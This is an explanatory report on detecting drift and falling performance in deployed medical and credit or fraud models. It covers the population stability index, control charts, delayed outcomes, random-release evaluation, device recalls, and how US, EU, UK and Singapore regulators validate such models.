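A model's inputs can change even when the patients or customers do not. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, found shifts that came partly from changes in laboratory tests. If a new test reports higher values for the same blood, a model may rate the same patients as sicker. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in lending where a new lender checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. A model that treats more than two recent enquiries as a warning sign then gives lower scores to people whose finances have not changed.

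The base rate can change too. When a flu season ends, pneumonia becomes rarer and a larger share of an X-ray model's pneumonia alarms are false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In lending, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found that models ranked later borrowers as accurately as earlier ones, but their Brier scores worsened by nearly 0.05, which is consistent with a change in the default rate.

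The relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can change after release. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained before vaccination to predict the risk of dying from COVID-19 would dangerously overestimate that risk afterwards. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how fraudsters change their strategies over time. If a model blocks large purchases, thieves can switch to small ones, which then become riskier than they were in the training data.

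Users also respond to the system. A sepsis model might use an order for a particular blood test as a sign that a doctor is worried, but the order means little once the hospital makes the test routine. An interviewee in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of lenders in Kenya, explains that customers could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more often, so the lender added other measures.

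Finally, a vendor can replace the model itself, whether it reads mammograms or answers a bank's customers.

### What to log

A team needs a record of each case to find the cause of a problem later: the time, the inputs, the score, the alarm threshold, the software version, the staff's response and the eventual outcome. The team needs the version to tell whether a fall in performance came from new patients or a new model, and the staff's response to tell whether the system got worse or people stopped following it.

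Some measures are available the same day because they don't need outcomes. They include the share of missing fields, the spread of inputs and scores, the alarm rate and how often staff override the system. Sensitivity, precision and calibration need ground truth, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) considers them better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

The team should choose a few main measures and set their alarm limits in advance. Every extra measure adds false alarms, and if there are too many, staff will soon ignore them.

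### The population stability index

Banks often track inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into bands and compare each band's current share, *p*, with its share when they built the model, *q*:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*).

Suppose a lender divided its applicants into five equal bands by predicted risk:

| Risk band | Share at development | Share this month | Contribution |
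|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and anything higher a substantial one. The change here counts as small, but if applicants in the five bands default at rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, the lender should now expect 7.7% of applicants to default instead of 6%. The index also doesn't show the direction of a change. If applicants had moved towards the safer bands by the same amounts, the PSI would still be 0.135, but expected defaults would have fallen to 4.3%.

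The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With 100 applicants in ten equal bands, the index exceeds 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. In large samples, formal statistical tests can flag changes too small to matter to most lenders. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a change from 50% men to 50.5% is highly significant (*p* = 0.0015). They suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is 85% in this example and easier to explain to a manager.

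### False alarms and missed failures

A change in inputs doesn't necessarily make a system worse. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. The arrival of COVID-19 set off their drift alarm, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed. They argue that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy. That makes sense if an alarm prompts a retest, but this alarm would have been a poor reason to switch the model off. Their method also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with samples of 4,000, but never with samples of 500.

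In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of tests, compared with 52% for a monitor of the outputs. The internal monitor also raised an alarm each time they altered the representation itself in six ways designed to leave every output unchanged. The main models were weak and the alterations artificial, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages. But the six alarms show that a monitor can detect a real change that makes no difference to any result a doctor sees.

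Input monitoring can also miss a failure completely. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, changed the outcomes in a set of 1.37 million loans without changing the applicants. None of the input or score measures moved, and none could have, because they don't use outcomes. This limit of the method matters most in fraud, where criminals try to make their payments look normal (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*).

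In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025), Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard left a fraud model unchanged for six months and measured its performance on real payments. The share of fraud it caught, by value, fell by 55.6%, and its false positives tripled. Standard tests of the model's inputs and scores did not raise an alarm until the fifth or sixth month.

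The team's own method, a second model that predicts the first one's errors, raised an alarm in the fourth month. It would probably start later in live use, because the researchers trained it on outcomes from the month just before the test, and a bank can wait up to six months for that data. The method also estimated the fall in fraud caught at only 34.1%. It is useful as an early warning but can't replace the actual outcomes.

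### A monthly chart of sensitivity

Once outcomes arrive, a team can plot them on a control chart, which marks the range that chance alone would rarely exceed. For a sensitivity of *s* and *n* true cases a month, the usual lower limit is

*s* − 3 × √[*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*].

Take a programme that screens 100,000 women a year and has about 50 cancers a month. If the system normally finds 80% of them, the lower limit is 63%, so the chart raises an alarm when the system finds 31 or fewer. Now suppose its true sensitivity falls to 75%. By the binomial formula, the chance of an alarm is only 2.9% in any month, and the average wait is 35 months. The table compares this programme with a clinic that takes 100 mammograms each working day and with a hospital that has 240 sepsis cases a month, roughly Michigan's number in the Epic study:

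| True cases a month | Alarm if the system finds | Average wait after a five-point fall | Additional cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 or fewer | 70 months | 42 |
| 50 | 31 or fewer | 35 months | 87 |
| 240 | 173 or fewer | 6 months | 72 |

With these limits, a system still at 80% would cause a false alarm less than once in 20 years on average. The limits are too cautious for cancer screening. Using two standard errors instead of three cuts the 35-month wait to about six months, but raises the false alarm rate to about one every 32 months. A false alarm leads to a review of records, which is much less serious than dozens of missed cancers.

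The programme could also detect small, repeated shortfalls by keeping a running total. Each month it would add the number of missed cancers minus 11, resetting the total to zero if it fell below that. At 80% sensitivity, the expected number of misses is 10 a month, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 75%, it is 12.5, so the total rises by an average of 1.5 a month until it crosses the alarm line. This method is called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites researchers who have used such charts to monitor medical AI.

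### Outcomes that arrive late

These waits are accurate only if the month's outcomes are already known. A missed breast cancer may take two years to appear, so even the six-month wait could become two and a half years. A programme can get earlier evidence by having two radiologists read a random sample of examinations that the system scored as low risk, although the radiologists will miss some cancers too.

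Card fraud typically takes one to six months to be reported. In a Stripe talk that InfoQ transcribed, the speaker describes a fraud model whose validation data were already two months old on the day it went live. Loan defaults take longer to appear, so an accurate model can look wrong when it is checked against young loans. For example, if 30% of eventual defaults happen in the first year and 1.5% of last year's borrowers have defaulted, the group is heading for 5%, so a prediction of 5% was right.

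This correction assumes that defaults arrive at the same pace as before. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) found that the pace varied. Depending on when the researchers took their snapshot of the data, borrowers with high credit scores took between 3% and 110% longer to default than those with low scores.

### Outcomes that the system hides or changes

Blocked payments and refused loans have no outcome to check, and they can make up much of the data. Issuing banks had declined about half of the transactions in one dataset that Sethi and colleagues used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a model only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants.

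A hospital alert can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 50 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and a model flags 40 of them along with 60 others. Its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 40%. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations, the records will contain 20 deteriorations among flagged patients and 10 among the rest. The measured sensitivity drops to 67% and the precision to 20%, and both would drop further if the nurses prevented more deteriorations. Retraining on these records would repeat the mistake with the asthma patients, because the model would learn that people who received extra care were safe without it.

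Hospitals can reduce the distortion by recording what staff did after each alert. They can also have reviewers read a sample of the notes, as in a silent trial.

### Letting a random share through

The most direct remedy for missing outcomes is to override the system in a small random share of cases. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (Manapat, 2015) describes this approach for detecting payment fraud. Suppose a company's model would block 10,000 payments, and the company lets a random 5% of them through. If 150 of those 500 turn out to be fraudulent, then about 30% of the 10,000, or 3,000 payments, were fraudulent. If cardholders also report 1,000 frauds among the payments the model approved, the model caught about 3,000 of 4,000 frauds, a sensitivity of 75%.

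The company can limit its losses by releasing fewer of the riskiest payments, though it has to release some payments of every kind that it wants to learn about. It then has to record each payment's chance of release and weight the results accordingly, so that a fraud released with a 1% chance counts as 100 frauds.

At $80 each, the 150 frauds would cost $12,000, and cardholders would have to dispute charges that the company had good reason to block. Making them pay for the company's measurements is hard to justify, so the company should refund them promptly and exclude large payments from the measurements. On the other hand, 350 honest customers would get their purchases.

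Random loans can do more lasting harm, since a borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. But *Expanding Credit Access* (2006) reports tangible benefits for some marginal applicants whom a South African lender approved at random. A lender that tries this should keep the loans small and choose applicants just below its usual cut-off.

A cheaper option is to estimate the missing outcomes statistically. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports a profit gain of about 8% from using such a method to decide how many applicants to accept. These methods rely on assumptions about refused applicants that records of accepted loans can't confirm, so even a small random sample is a valuable check.

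In medicine, withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients amounts to a clinical trial. It needs ethical approval and is defensible only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help.

### Who acts on an alarm

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) found that 79% monitored or evaluated at least some models after release in 2024, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% of respondents didn't know. The paper also found that 82% checked accuracy and 74% checked bias. The University of Minnesota reports lower figures from the 2023 survey, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, but these seem to leave out hospitals that checked only some of their models. Neither set of figures measures the quality of the checks, since a hospital that looks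 at accuracy once a year and one that charts it monthly could both answer yes.

About three-quarters of hospitals said several people or committees were accountable for evaluation. Sharing the work is sensible, but one named person should have the authority to switch off a system without waiting for a meeting.

That person's first step depends on the alarm. If missing fields or the PSI suddenly jump, they should check the data feed. For a likely fall in performance, Solozobov lists more manual review, a more cautious policy, committee review and a return to an earlier version. The team should withdraw the system at once if it causes serious harm, its inputs are corrupt, or its performance falls below the minimum in the original claim. The team also needs a fallback, because switching off a fraud model with nothing in its place would let every fraud through.

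Retraining may help, but it doesn't always restore performance. In the Toronto study, retraining after drift alarms improved predictions during the pandemic. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud models' F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell by 24% to 30% over four periods. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the unchanged model, but their scores also fell.

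### Recalls of medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI medical devices cleared in the US had been recalled, in 182 recall events (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

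*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices involved how people used them. The paper's main finding is that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, but the evidence is weak. Their estimated risk was 39% higher, with an interval from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. In the raw counts, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

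Recalls are a poor measure of drift. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware, so some of the faults may have had nothing to do with AI. A gradual loss of accuracy may also go unnoticed and never lead to a recall. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the American Hospital Association has asked for incident reports to cover risks specific to AI, since the current form's only categories are malfunction, injury and death. In the same consultation, device makers said existing quality systems were enough. Those systems rely heavily on complaints, so they can miss errors that doctors don't notice, such as a cancer that both the doctor and the software overlooked.

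### Retesting after an update

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version of each release and reassessing its performance claim whenever someone retrains the model, moves a threshold or changes how data reach it. The amount of work depends on the change. If only the threshold changes, the team can recalculate the results from logged scores and outcomes without rerunning the model.

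After retraining, the team should run the old and new versions on the same cases. If they disagree on 10 of 500 archived cancers, sensitivity on the 500 can't have fallen by more than two percentage points, and the ten cases show where the versions differ. If they disagree on 100, the update is effectively a new system and needs testing on fresh cases and another silent trial. The team also has to compare false alarms in women without cancer. Even if a regulator has approved this kind of change in advance, the hospital still needs to compare the versions on its own patients.

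A hosted language model runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can change the model, or the instructions and filters around it, without telling the hospital. A contract can fix the version and require notice of changes. The hospital can also measure how much the answers normally vary, then run the same test cases every week. If an unchanged model gives a different decision on about 8 of 200 cases from one run to the next, 20 or more differences would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks. That many differences would suggest a change but wouldn't show whether the model had become better or worse, so staff should review every output until the hospital has repeated its accuracy and stress tests.

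A total like this can miss a dangerous change in one type of case. If the model stopped sending patients with chest pain to the emergency department, only three or four of the 200 decisions might change. The hospital should include several cases of each serious emergency, run each one repeatedly, and stop using the system if it starts getting any of them wrong, whatever the total.

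## What regulators accept as proof

Regulators in medicine and banking review test results at different stages. In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that diagnoses disease. A US bank usually approves its own fraud or credit model, and government examiners may review that decision later. Models that set a bank's capital for market risk are an exception, since supervisors approve them and count the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. Hospitals can look up the FDA's decision on a system they want to buy, but bank customers have no comparable public record.

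### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the US market by a route called 510(k). The company names a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own product has the same intended use and is about as safe and effective. If the technology differs, it must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared by the end of 2023, of which 668 took this route. Another 20 used De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with no predicate, and three went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

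A claim of similarity to a predicate device is only as strong as the evidence for that predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) argues that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because many predicates never had rigorous clinical tests either. Small losses in performance could also accumulate across successive devices, as they can across software versions.

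The amount of testing varies widely. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of the devices it covered had an analysis of past cases and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. For the other 22.8%, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate. Skipping clinical testing may be reasonable for a minor change to a company's own product, but 19.7% of the devices that went through an ordinary 510(k) review also had none.

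Hospitals often can't tell from the public summaries whether the test patients resembled their own. Summaries for 323 of the 691 devices gave a sample size, and the median was 300. If half of 300 patients had the disease and the device found 80% of them, that figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Only 127 summaries gave the number of test sites, with a median of four, and only 31 described the patients' demographics.

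Clearance means that the FDA considers a device about as safe and effective as an earlier one for its stated use, but a hospital can't learn from it how many alarms will be false among its own patients. Some systems also reach patients without clearance. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without it, and MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 without a submission to the FDA, saying it didn't need one.

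### Changes approved in advance

A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. That is slow for developers who retrain a model every few months, so the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result will count as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. According to FDA records, the agency issued its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes a version issued on 18 August 2025.

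A plan for a mammogram system might allow retraining on images from new clinics if the new version finds at least 80% of 500 known cancers and flags no more than 10% of healthy women. It would not allow the company to market the system for women of 40 if the clearance covered only women of 50 and over. The plan should also limit how often the company can reuse the same 500 cancers in tests.

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a procedure for making new versions, so its staff may never have seen results from the version a hospital is running. A hospital should ask for that version's number and test results.

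The FDA's broader advice on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, was published in January 2025 and is still a draft. It covers a device's whole life, from design to use. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA asks developers to describe the model openly, validate it across representative populations, deal with bias early, and monitor performance after release for problems such as drift. Finishing the document was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even a final version would not bind companies.

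The FDA has also done little so far to settle what companies should measure once a device is in use. On 30 September 2025 it asked for practical ways to measure real-world performance, including how to detect and manage drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* says it is for discussion only and does not set out the agency's expectations.

### Three devices out of 1,357

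Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 to registered prospective trials (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026). Twelve of the 34 had posted results, and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

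To find the trials, the researchers ran a computer search of the FDA's 510(k) summaries for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the devices' names with words such as "mortality". The main search could miss a trial if it began after clearance, if the company left the trial's number out of the summary, or if its investigators registered it elsewhere. For example, the search would link the MASAI trial to Transpara only if a summary for Transpara cited MASAI's number. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trials, partly because they couldn't read every summary in full.

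An earlier count suggests that Abulibdeh and colleagues missed many prospective trials. According to MedTech Dive, a 2024 study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials, although the FDA's list was much shorter then. The two studies define their terms differently, but the gap is too large to ignore. Abulibdeh and colleagues also made a smaller error in the other direction, since their own table classifies four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

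The search found outcome trials for three of the 1,357 devices, but it may have missed tests of patient outcomes for some of the others. The broader conclusion still holds, because even 22 randomised trials is few for an industry of this size. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether AI devices are worse in this respect than other medical devices.

Many devices don't need an outcome trial. More than three quarters of those on the list are for radiology, where software may only sharpen an image or measure the volume of a heart chamber. Accurate measurements are enough if doctors already know how to use them. The makers of a system that detects diabetic eye disease can rely on older trials showing that treatment saves sight, as long as the system finds the same disease at the same stage and the patients get treated. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when a system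 changes who gets treated, as in breast screening, where overdiagnosis is a risk.

Outcome trials also need to be large. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied past records before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial measuring the health of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. A trial of 2,000 patients, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, a larger fall than most diagnostic software could achieve. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients in each group. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult had more than 9,000 patients and couldn't show whether the tool helped. A fixed minimum of 2,000 would therefore produce many inconclusive trials, and regulators should set the number according to how common the outcome is.

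### Medical devices that write their answers

The FDA has not yet decided how to judge devices built on generative AI, such as a language model that advises patients. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency doubts that tests designed for software with a limited range of inputs and fixed outputs will suit these devices. It released a discussion paper with 26 questions on 18 August 2026, and the paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

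Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, discusses a paper's proposal that the FDA rate a device on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA would then test the device's competence somewhat as medical boards test doctors, starting with benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. Further tests would confirm that competence in conditions closer to practice, for example with real patients' past messages, actors playing patients, a silent trial or a prospective study. Researchers already use most of these methods for other medical AI, and Lenz doubts that new names for them add clarity. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set pass marks for a device whose answers vary, which a tester needs to know first.

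### How US banks validate their own models

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, cites 15 years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation from SR 11-7.

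- Conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests. For a mortgage model, they might ask whether loans from years of low interest rates can support predictions for years of high ones.
- Outcomes analysis. The bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by backtesting or by checking predicted defaults against actual ones.
- Ongoing monitoring. The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

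Opaque models are hard to assess on theory because they often have none. The agencies accept that other checks, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models, may be more practical. Suppose a bank runs an opaque fraud model and a simple one on the same 200,000 payments, which include 200 frauds, and lets each flag 1,000 payments. The opaque model catches 120 frauds and the simple one 80, with 70 caught by both. The opaque model therefore catches 50 frauds that the simple one misses, but misses 10 that the simple one catches, and reviewers can study those 10 to see what it overlooks. But benchmarking has the same weakness as clearance by similarity. If the bank trained both models on the same faulty fraud labels, the comparison may not reveal the fault.

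All three parts depend on what the agencies call effective challenge, meaning criticism from people who can change the result. The critics need enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. A junior analyst who works for the model's developer might have the expertise but not the independence or standing. Doctronic's physicians reviewed their own company's prescription system in Utah, so they would have trouble meeting the requirement for independence.

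When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code and training data. The agencies still advise the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and data, and to compare the model's results with actual outcomes. A bank can use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, but it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

None of this is compulsory. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a minority of US banks, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. A customer therefore can't assume that anyone has tested a particular model just because the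 bank comes under SR 26-2.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers a neural network that scores payments but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly, and left each bank to choose its own controls for them. Their answers can vary from one run to the next, so they arguably need more testing than a conventional score. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency promised that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of such systems. In June the agencies were still planning the request, according to The Daily Record (2026).

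The OCC then acted alone, issuing a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the Trump administration's name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that controls should depend on what a failure could do and how much authority a system has, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

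According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may want a person to approve each output in some cases, and in others a person who watches the system and can step in. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is sensible because averages can hide such events. However, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do.

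Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many below the $30 billion threshold, so these questions may reach more banks than SR 26-2 does.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore

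The EU's AI Act will be binding in both sectors. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and most diagnostic software as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Developers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the Act doesn't quantify, so developers have to justify their own threshold. They must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. High-risk systems must cope with errors and faults and perform consistently throughout their lives. After release, developers must monitor them and report serious incidents.

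The sectors differ mainly in who checks the evidence. An independent organisation called a notified body assesses most medical software before sale, while the developer of a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance. Neither set of duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Medical software must meet the EU's existing device rules in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed applying the Act to medical devices mostly through those rules, which could change what developers have to show.

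In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The Authority expects these banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, and make a senior manager responsible. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes a credit assessment can count as one. The US agencies, by contrast, define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme does not certify firms' systems.

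In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would go further by applying to all financial institutions, whatever their size, and expressly covering generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would get more testing and monitoring. Firms would have a year to adapt once the guidelines are final.

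| Rules | Who judges the evidence before use | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices, 510(k) | FDA, by comparison with an earlier device | Reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths |
| US banks, SR 26-2 | The bank, under advice it may decline | Monitoring that the agencies recommend |
| EU medical devices, from August 2028 | Usually a notified body | Compulsory monitoring and incident reports |
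| EU credit scoring, from December 2027 | The developer | Compulsory monitoring and incident reports |
| UK banks with approved capital models | The bank's independent validators | Monitoring that the supervisor expects |
| Singapore's proposal | The firm, in proportion to the risk | Monitoring in proportion to the risk |

### How much proof to demand

Businesses mostly argue for lighter rules or for small changes to existing ones. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two device makers' associations considered the FDA's 2025 draft partly redundant. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for targeted improvements to model guidance instead of an overhaul. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating devices by independence and consequence, but warns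 that a badly calibrated rating system could delay useful tools and discourage investment. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, published in American Banker, credits SR 26-2 with recognising that not using a model is also a risk.

If MASAI's results apply, a region that screens 100,000 women a year with two readings each could save about 88,000 readings annually. Each year of delay would then use radiologists' time that other patients need.

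Researchers and some elected officials want stricter proof. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to pay for outcome trials when insurers cover a cleared device whether or not it helps patients, and they want payment to depend on demonstrated benefit. In banking, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to control agentic AI more closely. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have some of the tools they need. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny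 as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter in reporting that supervisors are paying closer attention to AI.

Much of the disagreement is about whether monitoring after release can make up for weaker evidence before it. The FDA's discussion paper raises this option for generative devices, though Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to allow it in the past. Suppose a mammogram system finds 80 of 100 cancers in its only test. Its true sensitivity could be from about 71% to 87%. If it is 71%, the cautious control chart described earlier would take about nine months to raise an alarm in a screening programme with 50 cancers a month. In that time, the programme would miss about 40 more cancers than it would at 80% sensitivity. Both figures would be higher once the delay in discovering missed cancers is included.

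The trade is therefore reasonable only where errors show up quickly and do limited harm, as with a card payment that the customer can confirm by text. For a system that can miss cancers, regulators could instead allow a limited release. The company would sell to a few programmes, have radiologists double-check a random sample of the examinations the system cleared, and report the results by a fixed date. It could sell more widely only if the results met its original claim. The FDA has left open whether its existing powers would allow every approach in its paper, so some versions of this idea might need a new law.
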